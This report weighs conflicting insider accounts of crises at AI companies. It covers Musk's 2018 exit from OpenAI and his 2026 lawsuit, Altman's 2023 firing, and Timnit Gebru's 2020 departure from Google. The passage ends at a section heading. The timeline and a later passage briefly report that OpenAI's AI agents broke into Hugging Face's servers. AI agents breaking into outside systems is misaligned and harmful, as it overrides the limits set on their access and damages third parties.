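# Conflicting insider accounts of crises at AI companies, and what can be learned from them

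## The companies, the people and the kinds of evidence

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that day that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". On 12 May 2026 Altman told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that he had not been trying to deceive the board, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

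Clashes like this one recur at AI companies, and outsiders have few ways to settle them. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, said it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to disclose so little. Much of what the public knows therefore comes from insider accounts, which are descriptions of an event by people who took part in it or worked at the company at the time.

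One version of events usually becomes the standard account eventually, and later reporting, books and policy debate repeat it without arguing for it. A standard account may well be true, but repetition adds no evidence for it. Even careful writers can easily rely on one, as the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) do in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They first write that worry about safety was "apparently" part of the motive for Altman's dismissal. A few pages later they drop "apparently" and treat the safety motive as a fact in their argument. They then concede that the directors may just not have liked him.

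### The three companies

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Musk gave $38 million and left the board in 2018, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). ChatGPT, released in 2022, made OpenAI one of the best-known companies in the world. In 2023, Brockman chaired OpenAI's board, Sutskever was its chief scientist and Mira Murati was its chief technology officer.

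For years Google did AI research through two groups. It built Google Brain itself and in 2014 bought DeepMind, a London company, then merged the two in 2023. The Google episode in this report took place before the merger, in Google Research, the division that then included Brain and a small AI ethics team. Google's researchers worked in an ordinary listed company, under ordinary executives, and no board with a special mission oversaw them.

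A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a rival in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. All seven co-founders still held senior posts there, so the people best placed to describe why they left OpenAI also have very large fortunes tied to Anthropic's reputation. According to Stokel-Walker, a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

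### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI's structure in 2023 was odd enough to need explaining, because it decided who could fire Altman and to whom they owed reasons.

In 2019 the nonprofit's board moved the business into a new for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The subsidiary capped investors' and employees' returns at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Fried and Reiter reproduce the notice that every investor received, which advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

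The nonprofit's board controlled all of this. On the morning of 17 November 2023 it had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Directors chose their own successors, and the independent ones held no equity in OpenAI. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, their only obligation was to carry out the mission. OpenAI's charter refers to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, a phrase that Fortune (2023) highlighted three days after the firing. (A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest.) The law firm Foley pointed out that the directors of a nonprofit still owe it the usual duties of directors, and that OpenAI's broad language may have made it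 harder to apply the duty of loyalty to a decision like this one.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, although it had by then committed up to $13 billion to the company. Four directors could dismiss the chief executive without persuading anyone who had money in the company, and no investor could vote them out for giving inadequate reasons.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to change this by turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake but lost control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, resisted, and OpenAI completed a different version on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, which has no profit cap.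 On questions of safety and security the company's directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The Delaware Department of Justice set out both conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). At closing the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

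Outsiders who read the same filings disagree about whether the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, describes the new structure as a significant downgrade from the old one, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly, but a great improvement on the 2024 proposal. Fried and Reiter, who worry that such boards have too much freedom to hurt investors, find the new structure very similar to the old. They particularly disagree about a clause that now lets holders of two thirds of the other shares remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. The critics think this weakens the nonprofit, while Fried and Reiter think it has little effect because the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements of its own choosing.

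Fried and Reiter seem to have the better argument about formal power. But the critics' stronger point is that nearly the same people sit on both boards and have a different duty on each. By September 2026, only two Foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, were not also directors of the company.

### The seven episodes

- **2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board. He sues in 2024, and the case comes to trial in April 2026.
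- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, co-leader of the team on AI ethics, leaves Google.
- **2020–21:** Dario Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and takes him back within a week.
- **May 2024:** The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, leave. OpenAI dissolves the team, and the terms of its exit agreements become public.
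- **July–October 2026:** OpenAI's AI agents break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later fires three safety researchers.
- **2026:** Employees resign from Anthropic.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

The ranking below runs from strongest to weakest evidence, based on how close the source was to the event and how serious the consequences of a false statement would have been.

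The first kind of evidence is contemporaneous documents, meaning messages, memos and records that people made before they knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. They are good evidence of dates, of who knew what, and of what colleagues told each other when they expected no stranger to read it. For example, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a 2023 memo to the board, Fortune (2026) reported. The memo is excellent evidence that Sutskever told the directors this before they acted, but much weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Sutskever was making a case. Selection is another weakness, since many of the private messages in the 2026 trial surfaced because a lawyer wanted the jury to see them. OPB described OpenAI's side using texts and emails to paint Musk as power-hungry.

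Sworn testimony is next, whether a witness gives it in court or in a deposition (questioning under oath before a trial, recorded and transcribed). Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyer can show them old documents, so testimony is good for getting admissions. Sutskever confirmed on the stand that he had written the memo, although he had since signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Testimony is poor evidence of intentions, since nobody can check what a witness says he intended two and a half years earlier. Witnesses also answer only what lawyers ask, and lawyers ask in order to win. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers spent much of Altman's cross-examination on whether anyone should believe him at all, citing Murati, Sutskever and Toner against him.

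On-record interviews, open letters and signed posts rank below that. People don't face perjury charges for what they say in them, but their names are attached, and later evidence can embarrass them. Interviews are most useful as evidence of the speaker's own position. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Bloomberg three days after the firing that "surprises are bad", he gave good evidence of what Microsoft wanted but none of why the board had acted. Interviewees also choose when and to whom they speak. Some have contracts with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company, so the clause may be the only reason they are silent on a point.

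Company statements reliably show what a company decided and which reason it is prepared to defend in public. They tend to be short, and lawyers usually vet them. The announcement of Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023 gave the board's reason in a single sentence. The board also said that Brockman would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. He resigned in protest the same day, but the announcement is still a fair record of what the directors expected him to do.

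When a source is anonymous, the reporter knows who is talking but the reader does not, so the reader cannot weigh the source's motive or ask whether the source was in the room. In the first days of a crisis, there may be no better evidence. Small details deserve particular caution. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public announcement, according to an Axios report that Fortune passed on, or with "a few minutes notice", according to a Bloomberg report that Fried and Reiter quote. Neither sentence names the person who supplied the figure. It is safe enough to conclude that Microsoft had almost no warning, but the exact number is too uncertain to rely on.

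Secondhand testimony, a statement about something the speaker learned from someone else rather than witnessed, ranks last. This is true even of testimony under oath, because the oath covers only the speaker's honesty about what they heard. Secondhand testimony is mainly useful for showing what people inside the company believed when they acted, which can matter a great deal if they were wrong.

The ranking bends in particular cases. A named witness who attended a meeting beats an email about it from someone who did not.

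### Three sorts of disagreement, and a test

Some accounts conflict over what happened. Musk accuses Altman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*), while OpenAI's lawyers say Musk at first supported plans for a for-profit.

Other accounts agree on what happened but conflict over why. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the three say it punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

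Some accounts conflict only over what to call an event. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit", while Fortune (2025) reported a restructuring into "a more traditional for-profit corporation". Both said that the nonprofit still controls the business.

Before trying to settle a dispute, it helps to work out what kind of dispute it is. An old email may show whether Musk backed a for-profit, but it can't show whether "nonprofit" is the right word for a foundation that controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because that depends on what the word is for. Altman's testimony and the board's statement are partly about different things, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. The directors described the information that reached them, and Altman described what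 he intended. A chief executive can fail to give a board information it needed without meaning to deceive anyone.

Where two accounts do compete, this report looks for evidence that one predicts and the other does not. The strength of that evidence can be expressed as a ratio of how likely it would be if the first account were true to how likely it would be if the second were. A document four times as likely under one account multiplies the odds in that account's favour by four. Evidence that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid it is.

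Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, wrote that the company told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). This fits OpenAI's account, in which he broke a rule on sensitive information, but it fits the researchers' account just as well, since a company looking for a pretext would also name a rule. It would help more to compare the messages themselves with the written policy, and to know how OpenAI treated colleagues who shared similar material but had never criticised the company. OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible if it had dismissed them too, and the researchers' more plausible if it had not.

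The test works less well when both accounts are partly true. An employee may have broken a real company rule, and managers may still have looked harder for the breach because of who the employee was.

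## Elon Musk's exit from OpenAI in 2018 and the 2026 trial

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He and his co-founders disagree about why, and each side seems to be partly right.

In Musk's account, he paid for a charity and other people turned it into a business behind his back. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He says he stopped funding OpenAI because its leaders were deceiving him. Some sources say he gave $38 million, but his lawyer once said about $45 million, and The Republic reported $40 million plus four Tesla cars.

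In OpenAI's account, Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. Musk wanted a majority stake, full control and the chief executive's job, and the others refused. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. When they refused that too, he left, expecting them to fail. According to Quartz, Altman testified that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects.

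In 2018, Musk cited a different reason for leaving, a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, mentions this reason only in passing. It is consistent with either account, so it does little to show which is right.

### The negotiations of 2017

OpenAI, one of the parties to the lawsuit, selected many of the key documents and published them in two posts during the case. The first, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), includes long runs of emails. The emails do not always support OpenAI's headings, so their full texts are more useful than the headings.

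Musk had doubts about a pure nonprofit from the start. In November 2015, before the founders announced OpenAI, he told Altman that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. By July 2017 Sutskever was telling him that AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that in a conversation that month Musk had said a nonprofit was right early on but might not be any more. Musk's own emails agree with Brockman's account. On 21 July he forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "maybe another reason to change course".

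OpenAI is clearly right that Musk once backed a for-profit. The best evidence is that on 15 September 2017 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., acting on Musk's instructions, according to OpenAI. Musk would hardly have wanted such a company if he believed that OpenAI had to stay purely a nonprofit. But he may have backed a for-profit that he would run himself and still objected in good faith to one run by others.

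The evidence on control is more mixed. Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60% of the equity. Musk wrote nine days later that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's summary of that email quotes only the first half of the sentence. Musk went on to describe a board that would grow to 12 or 16 people, on which he would eventually have about a quarter of the influence. He was plainly asking for initial control, but the "absolute control" in OpenAI's heading is what his co-founders feared he would keep. Altman testified that he never believed Musk would step back, and there is no way to check that now.

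Sutskever and Brockman set out this fear on 20 September, in an email to Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. OpenAI's summary leaves this out. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. The full email makes it hard to see the dispute as a principled group resisting one ambitious man.

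Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over. He wrote that they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

This is probably the best exchange for Musk's side, because it shows that he objected in writing at the time to paying for somebody else's startup. More than eight years later he told the jury that he had given OpenAI "$38 million of essentially free funding". He may have held that grievance all along, or he may have reread his email before testifying. But he had asked for a commitment that Sutskever and Brockman would stay, and Altman's enthusiasm was not a promise about the future. There was also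 no contract. When the judge asked in 2025 why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without one, Musk's lawyer said the relationship was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported.

### Brockman's private notes

Brockman took notes on calls and kept a journal. Musk's lawyers obtained both through discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. The lawyers quoted passages in a court filing, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer versions in reply.

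OpenAI has a much stronger case on one passage. Musk's filing quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the longer notes, he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something that is essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". (The founders used "B-corp" for a public benefit corporation; a C-corp is an ordinary company.) Musk's lawyers had cut the part about becoming a company. But according to the same notes, he also said the nonprofit should still exist in some form.

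The entries for 6 November 2017 are much worse for OpenAI. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He did not want to say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He thought Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*, in Tom's Hardware, also quotes the court files, where Brockman called the moment their only chance "to get out from Elon". Elsewhere in those files he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

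OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever were considering a demand from Musk at the time. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that they would not quit for a while and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff. By OpenAI's account, they never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and convert later. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman explained the "steal" line by saying that they had been discussing whether to remove Musk from the board. Lopatto, who covered the trial live, reported Brockman's testimony that he and Sutskever decided against removing him.

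Brockman had no obvious reason to make himself look bad in a private journal, so the entries are strong evidence of what he thought that day. He wanted a for-profit without Musk, and he worried that Musk was not getting a straight answer. OpenAI maintains that Musk knew about this preference, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's own sentence about honesty. But he was writing mostly about what might happen, and the entries don't show that anyone went on to lie. Twelve weeks later he told Musk by email that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also mentioned a "very large appetite" among investors and a fundraising structure that Altman was working on. Musk could have taken the email as reassurance or as a warning.

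### Why he left

Brockman was replying to an email Musk had sent earlier that day, 31 January 2018. That email is the best evidence of why Musk left. Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he was not happy with how the others had managed things. He said he would cut his involvement to near zero unless that changed, and he left the board about three weeks later. He did not complain in the email about a plan to turn the charity into a business, which favours OpenAI's account.

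OpenAI overstates its case here too. In a heading, it claims Musk said OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. Musk actually wrote that he could see two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI funded by more donations and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and that perhaps both could happen. Brockman's November notes are better evidence that joining Tesla was being considered, since he wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla". OpenAI also says Musk told staff at a farewell meeting on 20 February to pursue the path they saw to raising billions, but it prints no record of the meeting.

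The Republic's summary of the court evidence is closer to Musk's account. Musk suspected that Altman and Brockman were planning a profit-seeking company, Altman tried to reassure him, and Musk decided to cut ties. Brockman's journal suggests the suspicion was reasonable, and Musk may have acted on it without mentioning it in the January email.

Altman put more weight on an email from 26 December 2018, which he said was "burned into my memory". Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The email shows how little he thought of OpenAI's prospects, but it is weaker evidence of why he left than the January email, because he sent it ten months after leaving. Donations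 of billions a year would have been extraordinary, and Musk may well have assumed that the money would come from investors, though he did not say so.

In March 2019 OpenAI sent Musk an advance copy of its announcement of the capped-profit company. According to OpenAI, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new business. The exchange is little help in explaining why he had left, but it bears directly on when he knew about the for-profit, the question that decided the trial.

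### From 26 counts to one question

Musk filed *Musk v. Altman* in federal court in August 2024. By November, his *First Amended Complaint* (2024) listed 26 counts, including racketeering. Two other plaintiffs had joined him: Zilis, who had sat on OpenAI's board after Musk left, and xAI, the rival AI company Musk started in 2023.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial and cited an entry in Brockman's diary among her reasons. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Musk dropped his fraud claims in April and said he would seek no award for himself or xAI.

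Three claims went to the jury:

- Breach of charitable trust: Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had taken money for a charitable purpose and used it for something else.
- Unjust enrichment: they had kept gains that in fairness were not theirs.
- Aiding and abetting: Microsoft had helped with the breach.

Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit. The judge split the trial into a liability phase followed by a remedies phase. Nine jurors would advise her on liability, but she would make the decision.

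The first phase of the trial lasted three weeks, with 11 days of testimony and argument. Musk testified first, over three days. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Nadella also testified, as did Toner and McCauley, who spoke about Altman's 2023 dismissal.

The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted beforehand that the answers on this deadline could end the jury's work early. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the charitable trust claim was too late if he had grounds to sue before 5 August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he had grounds before 5 August 2022. For the claim against Microsoft, The American Bazaar gives a cut-off of 14 November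 2021, three years before the amended complaint.

Musk said he found out in 2022, but OpenAI offered evidence that he knew by 2021, FindLaw reported. He said he had been busy and had read only the first page of some of the documents OpenAI sent him.

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers announced at 10:23 that they had reached a verdict, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. She said that substantial evidence supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

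So neither the jury nor the judge decided whether a charitable trust existed, or whether anyone had broken a promise to Musk. The jurors also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The jurors thought that Musk had known enough to sue years before he did, which weakens his claim that it all happened without his knowledge. The verdict is not evidence of whether his co-founders were honest with him in 2017.

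Both sides have claimed more than this. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the result confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. On a web page that was up in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that jurors had ruled against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence". The jurors had deliberated for less than two hours and decided only whether Musk had met the deadline for suing.

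### The appeal

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He does not appear to have filed by early December 2026, and there is no sign of a ruling. Reports of an appeal in July 2026 concern a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets. OpenAI says on its web page that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, but this seems to mean only that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

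Part of the original lawsuit may also be unfinished. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second trial on competition law. Federal appeals courts usually wait to hear an appeal until the trial judge has dealt with every claim.

If an appeal goes ahead, Musk will probably find it difficult, because appeals courts are reluctant to reopen questions of fact, such as when he learned of the for-profit. But the jury's speed and unanimity may not help OpenAI much. The law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

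### What the lawsuit did to the evidence

Without the lawsuit, outsiders would probably never have read Brockman's journal. Musk's lawyers forced its disclosure, and OpenAI then had a reason to publish the lines around the excerpts they quoted. Cross-examination also revealed facts that nobody had volunteered, such as that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes of PBS that such disclosures would help historians whatever the outcome.

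The case concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust and whether Musk had sued in time. No claim depended on why he had left the board. The deadline for suing depended on when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. That gave Musk a reason to remember himself as a distracted donor who skimmed his mail, and OpenAI's witnesses a reason to remember him as well informed.

The main witnesses also had much at stake. Altman and Brockman could have lost their jobs at a company worth $852 billion that was preparing to go public. Musk had given up any award for himself, but he owned a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's break-up. In 2025 he had also bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, according to Fortune (2026).

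One of the most memorable stories from the trial calls for caution. Altman testified that the founders once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it. Musk suggested that his children might inherit it, which Altman called a "hair-raising moment". This may well have happened, and OpenAI had published a similar account four months before the testimony. But Sutskever and Brockman did not mention it when they wrote to Musk in September 2017 about their fear of his control. They gave the example of his insistence on being chief executive.

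## Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020

Timnit Gebru's job at Google ended on 2 December 2020. Reporters had several of the key messages within days, whereas outsiders waited years to read the documents behind Musk's exit from OpenAI. The two sides broadly agree on what they wrote to each other, but Google says Gebru resigned and Gebru says Google fired her.

Gebru was known for research showing that commercial software for detecting gender from faces was far less accurate for Black women than for white men. She joined Google in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. They reported to Samy Bengio, who by late 2020 reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president. Jeff Dean ran Google Research.

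### The paper and the order to withdraw it

In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Mitchell, three other Google researchers, a graduate student and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. It was about large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. Google's own model, BERT, already helped run its search engine. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," reviewed earlier work and had no new experiments, and Mitchell thought readers would find it boring, as Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

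MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft that the magazine got from Bender. The draft describes four main risks. Training the models takes a lot of energy and money, so the benefits go mostly to rich organisations. The training text is too large for anyone to check properly for racist or sexist language. The effort might be better spent on systems that understand language or that learn from smaller, carefully chosen data. Fluent output can also mislead people. One of the draft's examples is a Palestinian man who was arrested because Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

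Dean knew about the paper by October. Gebru mentioned it when she replied to her annual review, and he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The authors submitted it for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. They then sent it to a conference.

On 19 November, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Gebru said Kacholia told her that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable, and that she had until 27 November to retract it or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia gave Bengio a list of objections that he could read to Gebru but not send to her. According to Gebru's notes and memory, the reviewers thought the paper treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and they wrote that Google had "engineered"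 its own uses of the models to avoid the problems.

Gebru replied with six pages of explanation and questions. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia answered on 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

### Two emails and a reply

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team.

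Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full text of Gebru's other email and of Dean's message to staff, but not of her offer to Kacholia, which the public knows mainly from paraphrases. Dean told staff on 3 December that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that Google reveal the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. If Google refused, he wrote, "she would leave Google and work on an end date". His version leaves out her offer to take her name off the paper but is otherwise close to Simonite's.

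The other email went to an internal list called Brain Women and Allies. Gebru told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She described her treatment over the paper as "silencing marginalized voices" and suggested holding leaders accountable, including through pressure from outside the company. Dean told staff that she had asked hundreds of people to stop work on critical diversity programmes. She had written that much of this work was useless, but she wanted her colleagues to change tactics rather than give up.

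Gebru was on holiday in Texas the next evening when a member of her team messaged her: "You resigned??" She then found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox. Kacholia turned down the conditions and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the email to the list showed "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google had already cut off Gebru's work account.

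### "Resigned" or "fired"

In his message the next morning, Dean wrote, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." He did not mention that Google had brought her departure forward or that Kacholia had criticised her conduct.

Kacholia's reply is the best evidence on this point because she wrote it to end Gebru's employment, not to explain the departure afterwards to staff or the press. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving in the email Kacholia was answering, which gives Dean's description some basis. But Kacholia chose the date and cited Gebru's behaviour as a reason for choosing it, which managers don't usually need to do when they are simply accepting a resignation. Vice reported that Bengio was unaware of any resignation. Alex Hanna, who worked for Gebru, called it "incredibly wild" to hear from a vice president that her boss had resigned when Gebru hadn't, according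 to DatacenterDynamics' *Google AI ethics co-lead says she was fired raising concerns over ethics*.

"Fired" is therefore the better word for what Google did on 2 December, but it leaves out that Gebru had told Google she would leave if it refused her terms. Google was entitled to refuse them, so she might well have left a few weeks later anyway.

Vice also argued that California law counts a case like this as a firing. The state's guidance on unemployment benefits, California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, is less clear-cut. When an employer ends a job before a worker's announced leaving date, the state treats it as a discharge if the worker loses wages, and as a resignation if the employer pays the worker up to that date. Gebru had not announced a date, and her offer to leave depended on Google's answer. If each side reasonably misunderstood the other, the state finds neither a resignation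 nor a discharge. It would be hard for Google to argue that it misunderstood Gebru, since Kacholia's word "faster" shows she knew that Gebru meant to stay longer.

### Was it an ordinary review?

Dean told staff that the authors had allowed a day for a review that needs two weeks, and that the paper ignored too much relevant research, such as newer work on making the models more efficient and less biased.

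The first objection looks weak. According to figures from Google's own review system, which Gebru's colleagues published and Vice summarised, most approvals came just before a paper's deadline and 41% came after it. The colleagues were campaigning for Gebru and chose what to publish, but the figures are specific enough that Google could have rebutted them with its own. Dean also acknowledged that the paper "was approved for submission and submitted", without saying who had approved it. If the review was too short, whoever approved the paper shared the blame with its authors.

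Dean's complaint about missing research may have been partly right. The draft had 128 references and covered some of the work on efficiency and bias, but Simonite reports that one of its eight sections left out newer studies of energy use. Authors usually fix such gaps by adding citations, and Gebru and her coauthors had until the end of January to make changes, according to The Verge (2020). Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference later accepted the paper.

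The request to remove Google employees' names is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a laboratory that honestly thought a paper was poor would also want its name off it. Google's handling of other papers is better evidence. In December 2020 Dave and Dastin reported on a new review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. In at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Two months later another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained to colleagues that company lawyers had changed a paper on language models, playing down the problems it described and removing references to Google's technology.

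This is easier to explain if Google was protecting its image than if it only wanted better literature reviews. Dean himself told staff in February 2021 that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

### Why Google ended her employment

Google may have had different reasons for wanting the paper withdrawn and for getting rid of Gebru. The day after she lost her job, Gebru said Google had fired her for sending an email that managers considered inappropriate for a manager, NDTV reported. Eleven days later, she told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think it "was just about this paper" and was still trying to work out what had happened.

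Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One unnamed colleague called her behaviour "very far outside the norm" and described a heated argument she had started on a mailing list about AI papers. Gebru agrees that it was heated but thinks it did some good. Google told Simonite that managers withheld details of the review partly because they feared she would spread them around the company. Others at Google suspected a turf war with teams closer to its products. Simonite, writing six months later, could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why Google then acted so fast.

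Gebru also believes that racism and sexism affected how Google treated her. She told MIT Technology Review that before she became a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of his superiors, whether she knew she could "get fired for things". She said that others who had become managers at her level told her they had faced nothing similar. This is the right kind of comparison for a claim of discrimination, but it rests on her account of what they told her, and Google declined to comment on the interview.

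Gebru's critical paper clearly started the dispute, but the popular account that Google fired her for writing it is less certain. The only reason Kacholia is known to have given for ending her job immediately was her email to the list, and nobody outside Google can tell how much that email mattered compared with the paper and two years of friction.

### The protests, the inquiry and Margaret Mitchell's firing

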